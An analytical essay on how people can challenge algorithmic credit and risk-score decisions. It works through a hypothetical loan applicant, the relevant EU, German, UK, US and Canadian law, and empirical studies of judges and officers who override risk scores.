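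Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right to test a system with changed inputs, and supports it with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. This contrast is much less informative than it looks, because Stewart coded all the cases alone and expects selection to explain most of the difference. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a strong case could itself put them in the more successful group.

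What-if access wouldn't let A test the hospital stay, because the model has nowhere to enter it.

### A fact that the model never used

A's best argument is to present *overruling evidence*, a fact the model did not use that would reverse the decision if the lender considered it. Freiesleben and colleagues compare it to the handwritten notes and earlier drafts that a student accused of cheating shows the professor. The professor's suspicion may have been reasonable based on the essay alone, but it is no longer reasonable after seeing the drafts.

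Suppose the lender checks its files on the 1,000 past borrowers with A's profile to find out why they missed their payments. It finds that 100 of them missed payments because of a temporary illness, and that 8 of those 100 defaulted.

| Reason for the missed payments | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate | Lender's result from lending to all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing illness | 100 | 8 | 8% | +£14,000 |
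| Anything else | 900 | 172 | 19.1% | −£74,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | −£60,000 |

A's rate is now 8%, well below the threshold, so the lender should approve the loan. The new rate comes from only 100 people, but its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%, so even the upper end barely reaches the threshold. A may still fail to repay, as 8 of the 100 did. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, overruling evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing a normative error before the outcome is known.

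The lender should prefer the 8% because of the *principle of total evidence*, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947. It requires people to base a probability on all the relevant evidence they have. *The Principle of Total Evidence* (Schurz, 2024) connects it to the reference class problem. For a prediction about one person or event, the principle amounts to using the narrowest relevant class for which evidence is available. In Schurz's example, it rains on 20% of days in a sunny region, but on 95% of days after the barometer has fallen. Someone who has seen the barometer fall should use the 95% figure when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

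The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that following the principle never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided that the probabilities are reliable and the evidence costs nothing. We can see why from the table. Without knowing about illness, the lender has to treat all 1,000 borrowers alike, and its best choice is to refuse them and earn nothing. Once it knows, it can approve the 100, refuse the 900 and earn £14,000. If *a* and *b* are the expected results of lending to the two groups, then

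max(0, *a*) + max(0, *b*) ≥ max(0, *a* + *b*).

The lender can't do worse with the extra information, because it is always free to treat the groups alike.

Freiesleben and colleagues state a related theorem, that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is correct for a threshold of 50%, where wrongly approving someone is as bad as wrongly refusing them, but it can fail for a threshold of 15%. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 people with a default rate of 14%, and so makes 140 mistakes. It then learns that half of them have a rate of 10% and half a rate of 18%, and refuses the riskier half. It now makes 460 mistakes, 50 among the people it approves and 410 among those it refuses, but its profit rises from £20,000 to £50,000. Good's version covers this case because it includes the cost of each mistake. It also shows that using all the evidence serves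 the lender's goals, which may differ from the applicants'.

The principle is most persuasive when someone already has the evidence and ignores it. *The principle of total evidence reprised* (Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) describes a murder trial in Venice. The court gave the defendant a life sentence after a laboratory found the victim's DNA on a necklace from the defendant's home, although contamination was possible and an earlier test had found nothing. Investigators also had a fingermark in the victim's blood that didn't match the defendant and shoe marks that didn't match the defendant's shoes, and they had found no trace of the victim's blood on several of the defendant's belongings. According to the paper, the court considered only the DNA, even though the other results were already available.

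American credit law gives A some support. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* requires creditors to consider information suggesting that a credit history is misleading. It also requires creditors who assess the reliability of certain kinds of income, such as part-time earnings and retirement benefits, to look at the applicant's actual circumstances and not at group statistics. The NCUA, which regulates American credit unions, confirmed in *Federal Credit Union (FCU) Compliance with §202.6(b)(6)* (2010) that they may have to consider evidence from outside a normal credit report, such as a record of utility payments, if a member asks.

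### Where the argument weakens

Good's proof assumes reliable probabilities, but the lender has only estimates. Suppose it has records of just 10 borrowers with some unusual circumstance, and that their true default rate is 20%. There is a 38% chance that at most one of the 10 defaulted, in which case the lender would see a rate of 10% or less and approve people it should refuse. It would do better to keep using the 18% rate from the larger group. Knowing about a circumstance is always worthwhile, even when the lender has too few records to justify replacing the old rate.

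Usually the lender has no rate for a circumstance like A's, because nobody recorded it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that A must then explain why the illness matters, and that the two sides will have to negotiate. They could start by working out how strong the evidence needs to be. At 18%, the odds of default are 18 to 82. To lower them to 15 to 85, the evidence must be about 1.24 times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default. In the table, 11.2% of those who repaid had been ill, compared with 4.4% of those who defaulted, a ratio of about 2.5. An officer without the table could ask whether reliable borrowers would be at least a quarter more likely than defaulters to send a letter like A's. For an applicant who scored 40%, the required ratio would be nearly 3.8, so a sympathetic but ordinary explanation wouldn't be enough.

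Applicants also choose what to send. A may describe the recovery and leave out the empty savings account, so the lender needs to ask about both. Others may invent an illness. If those who do so default at the same rate as the other 900, the lender could accept about 170 false letters along with the 100 true ones before it lost the whole £14,000. That margin is fairly generous but would shrink quickly if people learned that illness guarantees a loan. The lender needs the default rate among people who send such letters, which may be higher than the rate among people who were really ill.

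Checking costs money too. The lender earns an average of £140 from each loan to someone who was genuinely ill, so a review that costs more than this loses money even if every letter is true. In that case, Good's theorem gives the lender no reason to read the letters. A would need a different argument, such as that the care a lender owes each applicant depends on the possible harm.

Some evidence may be better left out, even if it takes no effort to get. The law forbids lenders to use race or sex, although both may be statistically related to default. Schurz argues that such features become irrelevant once the decision-maker knows the properties that directly cause the outcome. This is a good reason to look for those properties, but a lender with two facts about A is far from knowing them.

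Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, challenge the principle itself. In the paradox, a forensic examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may judge an unclear fingerprint more accurately, but a court that hears about both the confession and the examiner's finding will then count the confession twice. A loan officer can make the same mistake by doubting A's letter because of the 18% and then weighing the doubtful letter against the 18%. To avoid this, the officer could assess the letter before seeing the score.

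### What a decision record would need to contain

Each of these grounds for reversal depends on information that the lender has but A may not. If the lender reads the letter and refuses A again, a useful record of that decision would need at least four entries.

| Entry | What it might contain for A | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| The data used | Two missed payments and 40% credit use, with sources and dates; the model version, the 18% score and the 15% threshold; how many comparable models would approve A | Whether the data are right, and whether correcting them or changing the model alters the result |
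| The circumstance submitted | A's letter and hospital certificate, the date they arrived and the name of the officer who read them | Whether they reached someone with the authority to approve the loan before the decision |
| Its judged bearing | The illness explains both missed payments, but A's income is still a third lower than before | Whether the officer considered A's own situation, and whether the reasoning is sound |
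| What would have changed the result | Three months of payslips at A's previous income | Whether approval was really possible |

The first entry lets A find wrong data and see whether the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model. The other three match the conditions for having weighed a circumstance. The judgement should be specific enough for A to dispute. For example, if A's income has recovered, A can prove that the entry about income is false.

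An officer can still write a plausible record for a decision made without much thought. The entry about what would have changed the result is the hardest to fake, because the lender can be held to it. If A returns with the payslips and nothing else has changed, the lender must either approve the loan or explain why the record was wrong.

A reviewer can also compare many records. Suppose a lender has recorded 500 letters about personal circumstances, and none of them changed a decision. If each letter independently had at least a 1% chance of changing the result, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing no changes in 500 letters. Any one of those refusals might be justified, but it would be hard for the lender to claim that its officers were free to decide differently.

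## What courts and regulators accept as proof that a case was considered

Few laws would require the lender to record all four of those entries. Courts and regulators usually ask for something narrower, such as an account of how the lender used A's data, evidence that a person took a real part in the decision, or reasons that respond to what A said. A lender can pass one of these tests and fail the others. It may even be able to pass with stock wording that it could send to thousands of applicants without considering any of their cases.

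### An account of how the lender used the data

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

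A's letter about the hospital expresses a point of view on the decision, so an EU lender that had refused A automatically would have to let A submit it. Article 22 doesn't specify how seriously the lender must then take it. The article also restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so the lender would usually need each borrower's explicit consent to include hospital stays in its model. This restriction protects people from being marked down for their medical history, but it also makes it harder for a model to use that history in A's favour, so a person has to consider it instead.

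Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency. For years, German banks referred refused applicants to SCHUFA, the country's best-known agency, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision (Hubrig 2026, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*). The EU's Court of Justice ended this in *SCHUFA Holding* in December 2023. It held that producing a score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. If an agency had calculated A's 18% and the lender refused everybody above 15%, the agency's calculation would count as the decision.

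In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what an applicant can demand. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. A Vienna court consulted an expert, who thought CK should receive the formula, her value on each factor and a list of scores the same formula had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check the firm's account.

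The Court of Justice instead required the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation. If the phone company had in fact received a worse profile of CK than she had, the firm had to explain the difference.

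CK's case shows why the explanation has to describe the procedure the firm actually applied. Someone who receives a clear, plausible explanation usually can't tell whether it is true, and the ruling gives only limited help with this. A separate part of Article 15 lets people see their data and check it for errors, which is how A would find a duplicate missed payment. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

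### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these rulings to four people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the Higher Regional Court of Dresden will rehear the cases, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. Like the method behind A's score, SCHUFA's method matches the data it holds on a person with groups of people with similar past profiles. It sorts those data into types, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history.

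According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), SCHUFA's estimates of the probability that one of the claimants would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across requests from the same bank, and its letter to him didn't explain why. The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weight of the criteria that most affected his score and to explain how much the score could show about him.

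SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had treated the score's effect on the person scored as irrelevant. The Federal Court held that people have a right to an explanation only if a business relied decisively on the score when it decided whether to make, perform or end a contract with them. It also found both parts of the Dresden order too vague, and the claimants may now reword their requests. SCHUFA says it calculates one of the scores, the "base score", only for the person's own information. If no business receives that score, the right doesn't cover it.

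Where a score was decisive, however, Pfitzer reports that SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind the rating it gives each type of data and how it weighs the types against one another. A list of data types rated from "++" to "–" isn't enough. SCHUFA must also address obvious puzzles, such as the widely differing scores. It can't avoid this with a general plea of secrecy. A court or regulator has to balance SCHUFA's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

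The Federal Court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive, because applicants can't see what goes on inside a bank. An applicant only has to show that the agency sent a score and that a refusal or other adverse decision soon followed. The court then presumes that the score was the main cause unless the agency casts doubt on that. Six higher regional courts had demanded more from applicants.

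Credit agencies had objected that German law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. The Federal Court refused to treat this duty as evidence that a bank had examined each applicant, because the duty does not show how much weight the bank gives the score in practice. A record of what the bank's officer considered would be much better evidence, and an agency would probably need something like it to rebut the presumption.

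Austrian law also requires an actual decision. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, overturned a ruling that had favoured a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically, but it hadn't established that this happened to him. Hubrig objects to the similar German rule because people can examine a score only after they have missed out on a loan or a home because of it. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to correct a problem in advance, but it would matter less to A, who has already been refused.

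### Whether such an explanation helps the person

A general description of the kinds of data a lender uses would fail the German test, but a template with blanks could pass it. The lender's software might produce this for A: "Your score is 18%. We start at 6, add 8 for two missed payments and add 4 for using 40% of your credit. With one fewer missed payment, you would have scored 14% and we would have approved the loan." The software could write a similar paragraph for every applicant. A's version would be true, specific to A and probably lawful. It would show how the lender used A's data, but not whether anybody read the letter, because the procedure the lender applied has no step for reading letters.

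A also couldn't use the GDPR to find out how well the 18% fits somebody like A. Pfitzer reports that, in the Federal Court's view, the right of access doesn't cover information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. The lender would have to say which facts raised A's score, but not how reliable the score is for people who missed payments while in hospital. A new German provision on scoring, in force since 20 November 2026, may fill part of this gap.

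SmarterArticles' blog essay *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) collects recent academic criticism of explanations that satisfy the law but not the person. A Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and a systematic review finds that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. The essay also makes the same mathematical objection as Freiesleben and colleagues, that the popular methods can't show whether a decision about someone was wrong. It concludes that companies may send people explanations that are lawful but almost useless. This seems fair for A but is too harsh in general, since the template above would be very useful to somebody who had missed only one payment.

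Two newer EU laws also cover decisions that are only partly automated. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. According to SmarterArticles, borrowers can ask for a clear explanation, ask for a person to step in, give their own side, and ask the lender to review its assessment and decision. A review would suit A better than an explanation alone, because the hospital letter could still affect the result.

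Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when all of the following are true:

- The system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes assessing creditworthiness and recruiting staff, but not detecting financial fraud.
- Somebody used the system's output to make a decision that has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
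- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives them the same right.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027, so lawyers may disagree about whether anyone can use Article 86 before then. An explanation of the decision's main elements should cover an officer's view of A's letter if that view affected the result. If nobody formed a view, the lender could leave the letter out and still explain the decision accurately.

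### A human being who could have decided otherwise

Regulators can also ask whether a person made the decision. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts without any human decision. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Drivers lost access temporarily if the software suspected fraud or customers rated them too low, and permanently if the low ratings continued. Blocked drivers earned nothing through Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the fine of almost €825 million.

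Uber could have been right that every one of these drivers committed fraud and still have broken the rule against fully automated decisions. The fine was for how Uber made its decisions, so it doesn't show how many drivers would have kept their accounts if a person had looked at their cases.

A company whose employees do take part in the decision is harder to assess. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so that the review is more than a token gesture. An Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar standard to Uber in 2023 and found that the company hadn't shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in blocking several drivers.

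Meeting these conditions comes close to weighing a circumstance. An officer who must follow the score fails them, and so should one who may approve the loan but never sees the letter, because the letter is relevant and the lender has it. To tell whether an officer meets the conditions, someone has to check what the officer saw and did.

The lender could add the stock sentence "A member of our team has reviewed your application" to every refusal. A regulator would want to know what was on the officer's screen, how long the officer spent on the case and whether the officer had ever approved anyone with a score above 15%. An officer who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read A's letter and compare it with A's payslips. Such figures can show that a proper review was impossible, but not that one took place, since an officer can spend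 twenty minutes on a file and still ignore the letter.

### When a human signature removes the safeguards

Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, covers significant decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means using personal data. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if a machine's recommendation strongly influenced it.

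So if software refused A, the lender would have to let A make representations about the hospital stay. If an officer examined the application and chose to follow the 18%, Article 22C would not require this. That is reasonable if the officer already had A's letter. But A might write the letter only after learning from the refusal that the missed payments were the problem. A would then be better off under Article 22C if no human had been involved. Whether Article 22C applies depends largely on how strictly regulators and courts interpret "meaningful" human involvement.

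Public authorities must also ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this duty in a House of Lords case about schools. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils for the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education minister thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the plan. He knew about the threat but hadn't found out whether the council could manage without the teachers, and the House of Lords ruled that his order was unlawful.

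Huq argues that this duty to inquire also applies to officials who sign what a machine recommends. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation should look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable for the decision.

Suppose A had applied to a council for a hardship loan, and an official signed a refusal that the same model recommended. The right question might be whether A can repay, rather than whether A's score is above 15%. To answer it, the official would need to know whether A is earning again and that the model has no data about illness. The council could correctly tell the official that the model is well calibrated. That would help with the question about the system, but the official would still lack both facts.

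The duty is weaker than this example may suggest. Huq cites a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, in which the court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. An authority doesn't break the law just because further inquiries would have been sensible. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, so the missing facts must be important enough that deciding without them was irrational. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this test is strict enough for decisions that depend on AI. Huq thinks it can be, because information about a system becomes more important the more an official relies on it. The duty applies only to public authorities, so it doesn't bind private lenders.

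Stock wording would be weak evidence that a case was considered. An official may sign a statement such as "I have considered all the relevant information", but a judge who applies *Tameside* looks at what information the official had. If the official didn't know that the model ignores illness and never asked whether A was back at work, signing the statement doesn't correct those failures. Even with all the right information in the file, the official could give it no thought.

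### A warning on every score

Some courts look for proof that a case was considered in the decision-maker's reasons. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence in which the trial judge had referred to COMPAS, an American tool for predicting recidivism. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge cited this among the reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the score described a group and that he had a right to an individual sentence.

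The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It helped that the trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

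The Wisconsin court wanted assurance that the score hadn't determined the judge's decision, whereas A wants evidence that the hospital stay could have changed the lender's. A judge can easily say that the score made no difference, but the claim is hard to check. If it is true, it is also unclear why the judge needed the score.

The court also required every report that gives a judge a COMPAS score to include a written warning. Among other things, the warning must explain that the company keeps its method secret and that scores based on group data identify "groups of high-risk offenders—not a particular high-risk individual". The wording is deliberately the same for every defendant, so although it gives the judge a reason to ask how Loomis might differ from the group, it isn't evidence that the judge did ask.

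### How little a judge may say

The US Supreme Court has dealt more directly with cases in which a defendant raises personal circumstances and the judge responds only briefly. Federal judges must consult the Sentencing Guidelines, which recommend a range for each combination of offence and criminal record. The commission that wrote them used data on past sentences as part of its starting point. A range is a recommendation rather than a prediction, but like the lender's 18%, it applies equally to people with the same recorded features until someone gives a reason to treat them differently.

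Victor Rita's sentencing range for perjury and related offences was 33 to 41 months. He asked for less because of his poor health, his long military service and the danger he might face in prison after working in criminal justice. The judge listened to these arguments, said the range was not inappropriate and imposed 33 months. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court found this brief explanation sufficient. It said a judge should say enough to show that "he has considered the parties' arguments" and has a reasoned basis for the decision. A few words can be enough if the arguments are simple, the sentence is within the range and the record shows that the judge listened to the defendant's arguments.

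Later that year, *Gall v. United States* concerned a judge who departed from the Guidelines. As a student, Brian Gall had joined a group that sold ecstasy. He left it after several months, gave up drugs, finished his degree and built a business before the authorities charged him. The Guidelines recommended at least 30 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation and explained why in detail. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, saying that judges must make an individual assessment of the facts and that a major departure from the range needs a stronger justification than a minor one.

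Together, the two cases make it easier to follow the range than to leave it. A good argument for this is that the range reflects experience with many other cases. But if the lender adopted the same rule, an officer could confirm A's refusal in one sentence but would have to write a page to approve the loan. Some busy officers would refuse A to avoid writing the page, and their one-sentence reasons would look the same as those of colleagues who had thought carefully about the letter.

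In *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018), the judge used a printed form to rule on a request for a shorter sentence. Adaucto Chavez-Meza was serving 135 months for a drug offence, the lowest sentence in his range, when the authorities reduced the range to 108 to 135 months. He asked for 108 months and pointed to courses he had taken in prison, but the judge chose 114. The form certified that the judge had considered the request and the relevant legal factors, but gave no reason for the extra six months.

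The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that this was enough. The same judge had imposed the original sentence and explained it at the time, and the majority thought the matter simple. It added that a judge might have to say more in other cases. Justice Kennedy dissented with two colleagues, though he thought only a little more explanation was necessary.

So stock wording can pass this test, at least when the rest of the record supports it. The form alone doesn't show whether the judge considered the prison courses and gave them little weight or overlooked them, so the majority relied on the transcript of the first hearing as well. A lender normally has no hearing or transcript, so if its only evidence is a letter saying that it has considered everything A sent, it has nothing comparable to support that claim.

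### Reasons that have to respond

The Supreme Court of Canada asked for more in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. Nearly everyone born in Canada is a citizen, with an exception for children of foreign diplomats and of other representatives or employees of a foreign government. An official cancelled Vavilov's citizenship because she thought the exception included the children of spies. Her reasons didn't address important points against this reading, such as a neighbouring provision and earlier court decisions that linked the exception to diplomatic immunity.

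The Court found the decision unreasonable. It said that an official's reasons must "meaningfully account for the central issues and concerns" that people raise. Officials don't have to answer every argument, but if they fail to address a central one, a court may doubt that they were alert to it. It is rarely enough to repeat the law, summarise what the person said and announce a conclusion. The reasons must also reflect the stakes, so officials must explain more when a decision could have severe consequences for someone. Cen and Raghavan similarly want decision-makers to take more care when the possible harm is greater.

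*Vavilov* and *Chavez-Meza* differ on what a court may infer from a decision-maker's silence. In *Chavez-Meza*, the majority was willing to assume that the judge had considered the prison courses, although the form didn't mention them. Under *Vavilov*, a court has reason to suspect that nobody considered a central argument if the official doesn't answer it. A federal judge who has already held a hearing may deserve more trust than an official who decides on paper. A lender's refusal is more like the official's decision, although *Vavilov* applies only to Canadian public bodies.

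The hospital stay is clearly A's central argument. A letter that ignored it would fail a test like this one, and the sentence "We have considered your hospital stay, but it does not outweigh your credit history" should fail too. The lender could send that sentence to anyone who had been in hospital, and it doesn't explain why A's stay wasn't enough. The table shows how several possible sentences in a refusal letter would fare.

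| Sentence in the letter to A | What it would help the lender to prove | What A still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "With credit use of 10%, we would have approved the loan." | How it used A's data, as the GDPR requires | Whether anyone read about the hospital stay |
| "An officer with power to approve loans reviewed your file." | That the decision wasn't fully automated, if its records confirm this | What the officer thought of the illness |
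| "We have considered your letter and all other relevant factors." | That it considered the letter, if a fuller record supports this, as in *Chavez-Meza* | Why the letter made no difference |
| "The illness explains the missed payments, but your income is still a third lower than before." | That it answered A's central argument, as *Vavilov* would require | Whether the officer reached this view before or after deciding to refuse |

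Only the sentence about income would be false or pointless in most other applicants' letters, and only that sentence gives A something to dispute about A's own recovery. If A's payslips disproved it and the lender then gave another reason, a reviewer would be entitled to ask why the lender hadn't given that reason the first time.

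## Whether people who depart from a score judge better

Most of these legal tests assume that an officer who is free to depart from the score will sometimes correct a mistake. The older comparisons of formulas and human judges don't show whether this is true, because they mostly tested the two separately. An officer at A's lender would see the 18%, read the letter, and then either follow the score's recommendation or depart from it, which is called an *override*. Researchers have studied overrides in courts, parole offices and child protection, and the results are mostly discouraging, with some important exceptions.

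### Judging a decision when the outcome is missing

If an officer approves A against the score, the lender will eventually learn whether A repays. But it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so defaults among approved borrowers reveal only some of the officers' mistakes.

Officers also differ in strictness. One who approves 90% of applicants will usually see more defaults than one who approves 60%, even if both are equally good at recognising reliable borrowers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separate skill from strictness by comparing each bail judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants:

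effect of overrides = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm).

*M*(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who miss a court date or face a new arrest. *M*(algorithm) is what that share would have been if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

Court records contain the first number but not the second, because the judge detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. If cases are assigned at random, the second number can be estimated. Suppose A's lender allocates applications to its officers at random, and one officer approves 80% of applicants, of whom 12% default. To assess this officer, the lender needs the default rate among the 80% of applicants with the lowest scores, including those the officer refused. It can estimate that rate from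 the other officers' results, because they dealt with similar applicants. Suppose the default rate was 7% for officers who approved 70% of this low-scoring group, 8% for those who approved 80% of it, and 9% for those who approved 90%. Extending the trend to an officer who approves the whole group gives a default rate of 10%. The first officer's overrides therefore raised defaults by two percentage points.

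The estimate is only as accurate as the extended line, although the line doesn't have to be extended far if some officers approve nearly everybody in the group. The method also assumes that the officers and the algorithm have the same goal.

### Bail judges in an American city

Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges were assigned to cases almost at random. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so officially they had the same goal as the algorithm. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

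On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The second estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 97%. But the totals also suggest that the judges as a group did worse than random release, since 15.9% of the defendants they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everybody.

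The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, since judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half fairly well. The better judges didn't differ from the rest in experience, gender, political affiliation or how often they overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to beat the algorithm.

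Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm for defendants with similar recorded features, so they seem to differ in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a hearing for another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

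The "better" group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the study compares clearly weak judges with all the others. The judges also generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The study is strong evidence against trusting quick impressions of a file, but weaker evidence about an officer who reads A's letter and checks A's payslips.

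Another bail study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024), had a different result. In this randomised trial, a risk score didn't make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a large language model would have made them less accurate. The 90% figure is therefore a finding about one city and one algorithm, and we shouldn't expect the same figure for loan officers.

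### Judges with another aim

Departing from a score can be defensible even when it makes the prediction worse. In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began to use risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation that low scorers avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore took account of the scores, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations to avoid imprisonment. Overall imprisonment didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

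This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but increased sentences for the young.

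A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old because young people seem less blameworthy hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. This defence is weaker for a lender, which mainly wants to know who will repay. A loan officer who thinks it unfair to hold an illness against A has a reason to approve the loan, but that unfairness isn't evidence that A will repay.

### Overriding for facts the score already counts

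American federal probation officers use a tool that sorts people under supervision into four risk levels, and they may override it by moving someone to another level. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people. Officers overrode the tool for about 11% of them, nearly always to raise the risk level.

The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

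| Type of override | People | AUC of the tool's level | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies, such as on mental illness | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex offence policy reduced accuracy the most, because officers moved nearly everyone it covered to the highest level and so lost the distinctions between them. The policy replaced one group rule with another and ignored individual circumstances. The discretionary overrides are closer to A's case. Officers had to justify them in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but accuracy still fell slightly. Their most common reason was substance abuse, in 25% of cases, and another 10% cited criminal history, both of which the tool already counts.

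A loan officer could easily make the same mistake. An applicant who has missed one payment and uses 40% of their credit scores 14% under the lender's equation, including 4 points for the missed payment, and qualifies. An officer who refuses the loan out of unease about the missed payment has in effect added those 4 points again and treated the applicant as an 18% risk.

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found a similar decline across 21 studies of eight tools. In studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.593.

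These figures have a weakness because an override also changes how officers treat the person. When an officer moves someone to a higher level, that person gets closer supervision, and if the supervision prevents a crime, a correct override looks like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues dismiss this explanation because the overridden group had the same overall arrest rate, 15%, under the tool's levels and under the adjusted ones. But the two rates had to match, because both describe the same people after the same supervision.

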